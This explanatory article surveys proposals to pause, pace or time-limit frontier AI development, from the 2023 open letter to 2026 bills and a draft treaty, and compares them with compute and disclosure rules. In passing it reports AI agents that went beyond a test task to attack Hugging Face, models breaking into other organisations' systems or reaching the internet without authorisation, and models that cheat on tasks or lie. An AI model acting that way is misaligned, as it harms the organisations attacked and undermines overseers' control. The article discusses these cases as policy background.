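# Pause and time-limit proposals for AI development, and why they have received less policy attention than other measures

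## What a pause or time limit would stop, for whom and for how long

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to a defined part of the work of building more capable artificial intelligence. A halt imposed by law or treaty is usually called a "moratorium". A time limit is the part of such a restraint that sets how long a halt lasts, how long a company must wait before putting a new model to a given use, or the date by which governments must act.

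The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not stop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, did not sign, but three and a half years later Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In the same month, Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, went much further. Their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently outlaw the most powerful kind of AI and halt advanced development short of it until a new agency has written rules. Governments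 have mostly legislated about computing power and about what companies must disclose.

These people disagree about what to stop, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing how companies make a model.

### From training run to release

The proposals concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The first stage of making one is pretraining, in which engineers use thousands of specialised chips to feed enormous quantities of text to a neural network, in effect a vast set of adjustable numbers, or "weights". At each step the network predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the prediction a little better. Results improve fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power, or "compute". Nobody quite knows why. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei called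 the pattern "almost entirely an empirical fact". Because of this pattern, regulators can treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be.

The next stage is post-training, "in which we steer how the model behaves", as Amodei puts it in a passage quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and they can test or use any of these before training ends. Internal deployment follows, when the company's own staff begin to use the model for work such as programming and research on its successors. Finally, the company releases the model to customers.

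A halt can apply at any of these stages. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, postponed the full internal deployment of another, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI had earlier stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

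Even at a single stage, how much a delay blocks depends on how the rule is drafted. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) considers a rule that makes developers test a new model for a fixed period before their staff may use it. Such a rule could block only the use of the checkpoint being tested, or also the training of the next one. The post favours the narrower version, because the broader one would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The drafter must also decide when the testing period starts. A period that starts at the first checkpoint may end before training does, while starting at the last checkpoint means staff must wait to use the finished model.

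### Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and alignment

The 2023 letter did not mention internal use. It became a target because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from the full version, in which an AI builds its successor with no human taking part, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wrote in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors alone but might "in the near future". AI assistance to human developers is already well under way. The Straits Times reported that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published findings that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

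Amodei proposes a narrow remedy, a fixed waiting period during which developers may not use a newly trained model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that research continues during the wait, because staff keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but a legislator may define it differently. Sanders and Casar would count any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They would also count a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*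 (2026) gives the first test as exceeding human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' own summary also includes matching it. Under the summary's wording, a system that only matched human performance would be illegal, and a court might have to decide whether some existing models already qualify.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. When it fails, a capable system may do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents working on a test task went beyond it and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many people who want a halt "until AI is safe" are thinking mainly of alignment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues under which a halt would last until there is an "established consensus" that methods of aligning superintelligence work.

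### Four features of any proposal

Four features are enough to describe a proposal: which work stops, whom the rule binds, how long the rule lasts, and what ends it (the exit condition). The exit condition may be a date, a finding or someone's decision.

If Congress banned American companies from training any model larger than today's largest for five years, none of them would have a larger model when the law expired. If it instead banned releasing such models, the companies could keep training them. By the end of the five years, each company might have trained several generations, using each one to help build the next, without the public seeing any of them. For much the same reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer testing before release as "pacing", the current word for slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it.

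Pacing and pausing can also be more alike than their advocates suggest. Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his waiting period is a halt, since it stops one use of one model for a couple of months. It is very different from stopping all frontier training because of what it stops and for how long, not because it is called pacing.

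The table below applies the four features to the main proposals since 2023. Among the names in it, Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer on AI risk who thought the 2023 letter too weak. PauseAI is a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht. *A Narrow Path* is a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues. The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Statement on Superintelligence are open appeals from 2025; the Future of Life Institute organised the second. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's "Plan A".

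Two of the 2026 entries would create the means to slow AI development without yet slowing it. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June statement that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies later asked the government to support work on the tools that pacing would need. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* is the source for the terms of Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

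| Proposal | Which work stops | Whom it binds | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Expiry of the period |
| Yudkowsky (March 2023) | Large training runs | Everyone, worldwide | Indefinite | No fixed condition |
| PauseAI (from May 2023) | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | All developers, through international agreement | No fixed length | Knowledge of how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
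| *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) | Development of superintelligence | All developers, through national laws and international agreement | 20 years | Expiry of the period |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (2025) | Training above a cap on compute | States that sign, and their developers | Possibly decades | Consensus that alignment methods for superintelligence work |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Uses and behaviours of AI that governments agree to forbid | Governments | Deadline: end of 2026 | Not applicable |
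| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | No fixed length | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Anthropic's "option" (June 2026) | Frontier development, slowed or paused | Frontier developers worldwide, with verification | Temporary; no fixed length | No fixed condition |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A (July 2026) | Frontier AI research | The United States and China jointly | A couple of years | Safeguards for further development |
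| Employees' letter (2026) | Nothing yet; preparation of tools for pacing | Governments | No deadline | Not applicable |
| Amodei, pacing (September 2026) | Nothing outright; capability growth slows | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries | An extra year or two, he hopes | Evidence of safety at successive checkpoints |
| Sanders and Casar, ban (September 2026) | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Any person or entity under US law | Permanent | Nothing |
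| Sanders and Casar, pause (September 2026) | Advanced AI development | Developers under US law | No fixed length | A new federal agency with rules and a review process in place |
| AI Futures Project, lag (2026) | Use in AI research of models less than nine months old | US frontier developers | Nine months per model | Expiry of the period |
| annawang (November 2026) | Internal use of a new model, except safety testing | Developers of covered models | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Expiry of the period |
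| Amodei, waiting period (November 2026) | Use of a much more capable model to advance later ones, except safety work | Frontier companies | 60 to 90 days at first | Expiry, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei, capability thresholds (November 2026) | Training or deployment beyond a threshold | Frontier companies | No fixed length | Matching improvements in safety |
| Anthropic's own wait (November 2026) | Use of each new frontier model in research on upcoming ones | Anthropic | 14 days after training | Expiry of the period |

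The table excludes two other measures called a "moratorium" in the American debate. One is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, proposed in 2025, which would have halted regulation rather than AI development. Amodei attacked it in the New York Times, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts. The other is a halt on building data centres, which Fist, Khan and colleagues fear political backlash could produce (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

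### Compute measures and disclosure measures

Compute measures are rules about computing power, such as export controls on chips and training thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold only determines which models these duties apply to, so a company that performs them may train a model ten times larger the following month.

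A threshold can also be based on something other than compute. A US executive order of June 2026 instructs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that will determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026). The government then gets access to covered models for review, which also falls short of a halt.

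A hard cap on compute comes closer to a pause because it forbids any training run above the limit. But Finke notes that even a cap set below current practice would not pause AI development. Better training data and algorithms would keep producing better models from the same number of operations. Anyone who wants a cap to work as a pause would have to restrict those improvements too, or keep lowering the cap.

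Disclosure measures make developers publish or report their safety plans, tests or incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would apply that approach federally. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill does not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. A developer could fully report a serious danger and keep training without breaking the reporting rules. But the bill also includes an emergency shutdown authority, so a single law can both require disclosure and allow work to be stopped.

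## How much attention pauses have received compared with compute and disclosure rules

Pauses have received far less attention than compute and disclosure rules in enacted law, but not necessarily in legislative proposals or public debate. Governments have adopted many rules on chips, training thresholds and reporting, while no jurisdiction appears to have halted frontier training. International summits have produced declarations and expert panels, but no pause. In the US Congress, however, several of the proposals under discussion at the end of 2026 would let the government stop some AI work. Pausing and slowing AI development had also become central to public debate by then, which leaves the question of why this discussion has not led to law.

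### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter said AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilization, and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions for everyone. It also cited OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased compute. The letter argued that this point had already come.

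"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a six-month halt that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not arrange one quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the halt, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The signatories did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished system would be more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated the request as a halt on models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to measure than power, but a smaller model trained on better data can be more powerful. The signatories also did not explain how verification would work, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day the letter was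 published.

The signatories of the letter also gave policymakers a list of other requests: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They therefore proposed compute and disclosure measures alongside the pause. Over the next three years, governments adopted parts of the list but not the pause.

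More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the day it was published, and the total later reached 31,810. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist John Hopfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Anyone could add a name online, and some false names appeared on the list at launch, so the total is better evidence of the letter's reach than of expert opinion.

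The companies targeted by the call for a pause said little about it on the first day, according to Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then said on a podcast that he did not see how a pause would work (Fortune, 2023). Asked why he could not simply email his engineers, he replied that other companies would not be stopping, and that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". The signatories had also asked governments to step in if the companies did not act, so he disagreed with them less than it sounded.

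Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at an MIT event in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But he agreed with parts of it, according to Business Insider, and noted that OpenAI had spent more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a six-month halt might have had little effect on OpenAI, at least on its next main model.

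Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, objected that a pause "will simply benefit China" (Australian Financial Review, quoted in Fortune, 2023). Other critics thought the signatories exaggerated what language models could do and distracted people from harms already happening.

The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without a pause. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) lists what happened instead. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI enabled its model to handle images and speech, and Meta was reportedly preparing a model to rival OpenAI's best. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute concluded that "if anything" the companies had sped up.

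The letter had more success politically. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, its author said he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make people feel safe discussing one, which they then did. In May, Altman told Congress that he favoured licences for some AI products. Later that month, he and other industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) gives the full text, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but does not ask anyone to stop any activity.

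By September, Senate leader Chuck Schumer had convened about half a dozen hearings on AI, and the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, thought those commitments "not nearly up to the task". He now placed his hopes for "slowing down" in a British summit. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called this a "subtle reframing" of his original goal. When the six months ended, the institute published a statement headed *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It is hard to know how much of this political activity the letter caused, since millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time in the same months.

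### What governments adopted

The table lists the main compute and disclosure measures in the European Union and the United States. The chip controls are older than the letter.

| Measure | Date | What triggers it | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | October 2022, with later revisions | A chip's performance and its destination, above all China | A licence to export | In force; Congress may tighten them |
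| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025 | Any general-purpose model, with a presumption of extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Documentation; for the most advanced models, risk reduction and incident reports | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
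| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
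| US executive order on frontier models | June 2026 | Classified benchmarks of capability | Government access to models for review | Depends on benchmarks that agencies must develop |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Signature by the company's chief executive | Internal and external safety audits | Voluntary |

Illinois's SB 315 is a further state measure in this field.

The European rules are the most demanding of these, and the only ones in the table that let a regulator bar a model from a large market. All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The extra duties apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

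For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

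In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. These cases will test how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules while a company was testing a model, unless the model got out and affected the European market. On that reading, the Commission could keep a finished model away from European customers but do little about a training run in California.

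The EU has enacted a delay, but to its AI rules rather than to AI development. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models already applied.

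American federal policy has been less stable. The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the September 2026 accord, which relies largely on voluntary steps such as safety audits. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

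None of these measures halts AI development, and Business Standard notes that the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set no limit on how quickly models can improve themselves.

Governments have stopped the use of particular AI products for short periods. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 over privacy. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, which users had been prompting to make sexual images of people without their consent. Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks and the Philippines' five days. These blocks had conditions for lifting them, but they did not apply to the development of new models.

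### Bills and summits

Proposals in Congress look quite different from enacted law. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes seven sets of proposals on the safety of frontier models, five of which would forbid some AI work or let officials stop it.

Three of the five contain outright prohibitions. One is the Sanders–Casar bill. Another, a framework from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. The third, a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists. The other two would create emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI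 Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents.

The law firm's note to its clients is good evidence that legislators were considering measures other than compute and disclosure rules. However, it is not a complete count of bills, and El-Sayed's and Khanna's proposals were still plans when the firm wrote it.

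The emergency powers in Lieu's bill are narrower than they look. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing do not count. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, but the new power might not have covered that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

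None of this has passed. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. That pressure had achieved little, as reflected in the title of a Roll Call article published the same day as Solender's, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

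International meetings have given pauses less attention than other measures. At the British summit of November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on safe development. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 promotes cooperation and equitable access. That same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel that will assess evidence on AI. The United States was one of the two countries that voted against. There are signs of change in Brussels, where the EU's AI Office briefed an advisory forum in November on the automation of AI research. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported interest there in a global deal on AI.

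### Counts of attention, and two moratoria of another kind

There appears to be no good count of how much attention each kind of measure has received. A useful count would sort a fixed set of bills, official documents or news articles by what each proposal would stop or require. Counting every document that mentions AI regulation would not distinguish a reporting rule from a training ban.

The available numbers do not directly compare the attention given to pauses with the attention given to compute and disclosure rules. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter, which suggests that support for a halt has grown, although the signers were self-selected and the two texts differ. There is no similar signature count for training compute thresholds.

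Searching for the word "moratorium" would be even worse, because it would also return the ban on state AI laws and the halts on data centres, the two AI moratoria that got furthest in American politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. That vote shows only that senators did not want to stop the states from acting, and does not establish that they supported restraining AI.

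Lawmakers continued to propose milder forms of the idea. A June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state rules for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A revision that Trahan outlined in November would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast.

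The other proposed moratorium, on building data centres, has done well with voters, a chance that pauses on AI have not yet had to the same extent. In the elections of November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, according to *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). Crowell & Moring put the number of successful measures at "over 40". Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for an immediate moratorium on construction, unseated the governor of Texas, and the governor of New Hampshire took up the same demand and won re-election.

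Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for an indefinite international moratorium, takes this as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself. He has some evidence, citing polls in which Americans of all political stripes favour a pause and one in which 70 percent of Democrats would have American companies stop unilaterally until Congress acts. The ballot results add little to that, because people vote against data centres over electricity bills, water and noise, and a town can reject one while its residents use ChatGPT. An exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite doesn't separate the two issues either. It found that 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote.

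Congress has treated data centres mainly as a question of cost. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect ratepayers from the cost of supplying data centres. Crowell & Moring mention no halt in the bill. At least one incoming member, William Lawrence of Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development.

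### From June to December 2026

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that voluntary commitments and transparency rules were no longer enough for some risks, and called for mandatory testing and government power to restrict dangerous deployments. He was asking for regulation rather than a pause, though Anthropic said the same month that the world should have the option of a pause.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A week later AI company employees published their letter on pacing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) judged that momentum for a pause or for pacing had reached a "historic tipping point" by 30 July. Altman, who thought in 2023 that the pause letter lacked nuance, said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

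Amodei's essay on pacing appeared in September, followed by the Sanders–Casar bill on the 23rd and the White House accord on the 29th. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got unauthorised access to the internet.

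Soon after the elections on 3 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of their agenda from the first day of the new Congress. On 30 November Amodei published his outline for legislation, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Representative Casar replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. By 4 December AP was reporting that Democrats would have a new chance to legislate when they took control of Congress in January, but that the president still objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

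## The case for stopping frontier AI development

Most people who want to stop frontier AI development fear what comes next, and would let the public keep using today's models. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the fear bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A calmer version comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they drafted a treaty to bring about the halt they want. Their argument runs as follows:

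1. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence reliably safe, and developers are not on track to learn how before they build it.
2. Nobody can predict, before training a model, whether it will have dangerous capabilities.
3. A mistake with superintelligence may be irreversible, because it could kill everyone or permanently take power from them.
4. So development must stop before anyone reaches the danger point, and it must stop everywhere.

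### What opponents reject

Scher and colleagues think nobody can make superintelligence safe because of the way developers build AI. Training sets a model's billions of weights automatically, and nobody can read those weights and say with certainty why the model did something, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers also fail to prevent "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into doing what its makers forbade, and they cannot reliably stop models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. Scher and colleagues reason that if developers cannot solve these fairly easy problems, they will probably not solve much harder ones in time. This is a good reason to worry but not a proof, and Scher and colleagues say that they do not fully defend the claim. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is further evidence that current training methods fail, but it does not show that better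 methods are out of reach.

Amodei is the best-known opponent on this point. In a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Some Anthropic researchers hope that AI models will do much of the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work, but think it would be an irresponsible gamble. Early models may be too weak to solve the problem, and one strong enough may already be dangerous. Developers would also have to trust the model's help, or find a way to get useful work from a model they did not trust.

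Other critics think the danger is largely imaginary. Semafor reports that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But the case for a halt does not depend on extinction being inevitable. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping, because governments impose strict precautions on industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Critics who reject this argument because they doubt the danger have to show that the chance is well below 10 percent.

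The evidence cited for the 10 percent figure is thin. It is a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which a minority, 38 percent, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are personal guesses that nobody can check. Yet Amodei himself has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. He and the advocates of a halt seem to disagree less about the size of the risk than about whether anyone can reduce it while continuing to build frontier AI.

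Few people claim they can predict what a model will do before it is trained. Those who favour capability thresholds think this isn't necessary, because developers can test checkpoints during training and stop when a test finds something dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that by then the dangerous model exists. Regulators would have to control everyone who runs a copy of it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring than controlling training. If the model can do AI research, it can also help its users get round limits on hardware by finding algorithms that need fewer chips.

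Another group accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks society can build defences and adapt, as it has with other technologies. The authors agree that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, wars and terrorist misuse caused by AI. They doubt defences would always keep up, since biological weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as when programmers fix flaws in their software, attackers may have the better tools at first. A takeover by AI would be worse than any of these, because nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

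Finally, many opponents accept that a halt would have to be worldwide and conclude that a halt is therefore hopeless. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught up. Amodei also argues from the existence of rivals, but concludes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

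The argument therefore also needs the premise that a worldwide halt is achievable and less dangerous than carrying on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, investors would lose money, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. On surveillance, they answer that a race might concentrate power far more, by leaving between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That answer works only if superintelligence is fairly close, because if it is fifty years away, the surveillance would start now and the benefit would come much later.

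### The draft treaty, article by article

The treaty has fifteen articles. Under Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Since nobody knows where the danger point lies, the promise also covers any activity that would "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so anyone who breaks the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

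Any country may join, but Article III puts the United States and China in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Under Article XIV, the Council could also amend the treaty for all members, who could only recommend changes. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join anyway, partly because members could buy and use AI chips while outsiders could not. That may be optimistic. By joining, India or France would place its AI industry under the control of two foreign powers, although the Council could admit more members later.

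Article IV limits training, using three thresholds:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No permission or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Permission and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, when further training an existing model | Prohibited |

The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, anyone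 could train freely. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach that threshold in roughly a week. The technical body could also exempt work it judged safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

Articles V to VII and Article X deal with finding, tracking and inspecting chips, so that countries can check on one another.

The treaty's most unusual provisions, Articles VIII and IX, restrict research. As Finke noted, a cap on compute alone does not stop progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years, which is less than half the treaty's cap. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind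 today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If researchers found a different approach that needed few chips, a cap on operations would have little effect.

Article VIII would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. They could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if the work did not advance general abilities. Article IX would require each country to set up an agency to enforce these rules with penalties, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor where they work.

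The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend the ones they propose as necessary. They point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, although the US Supreme Court has never settled whether that rule violates free speech. Enforcement looks manageable at the largest AI companies, which employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but much harder elsewhere, because millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI. The authors admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be enough to develop a new approach.

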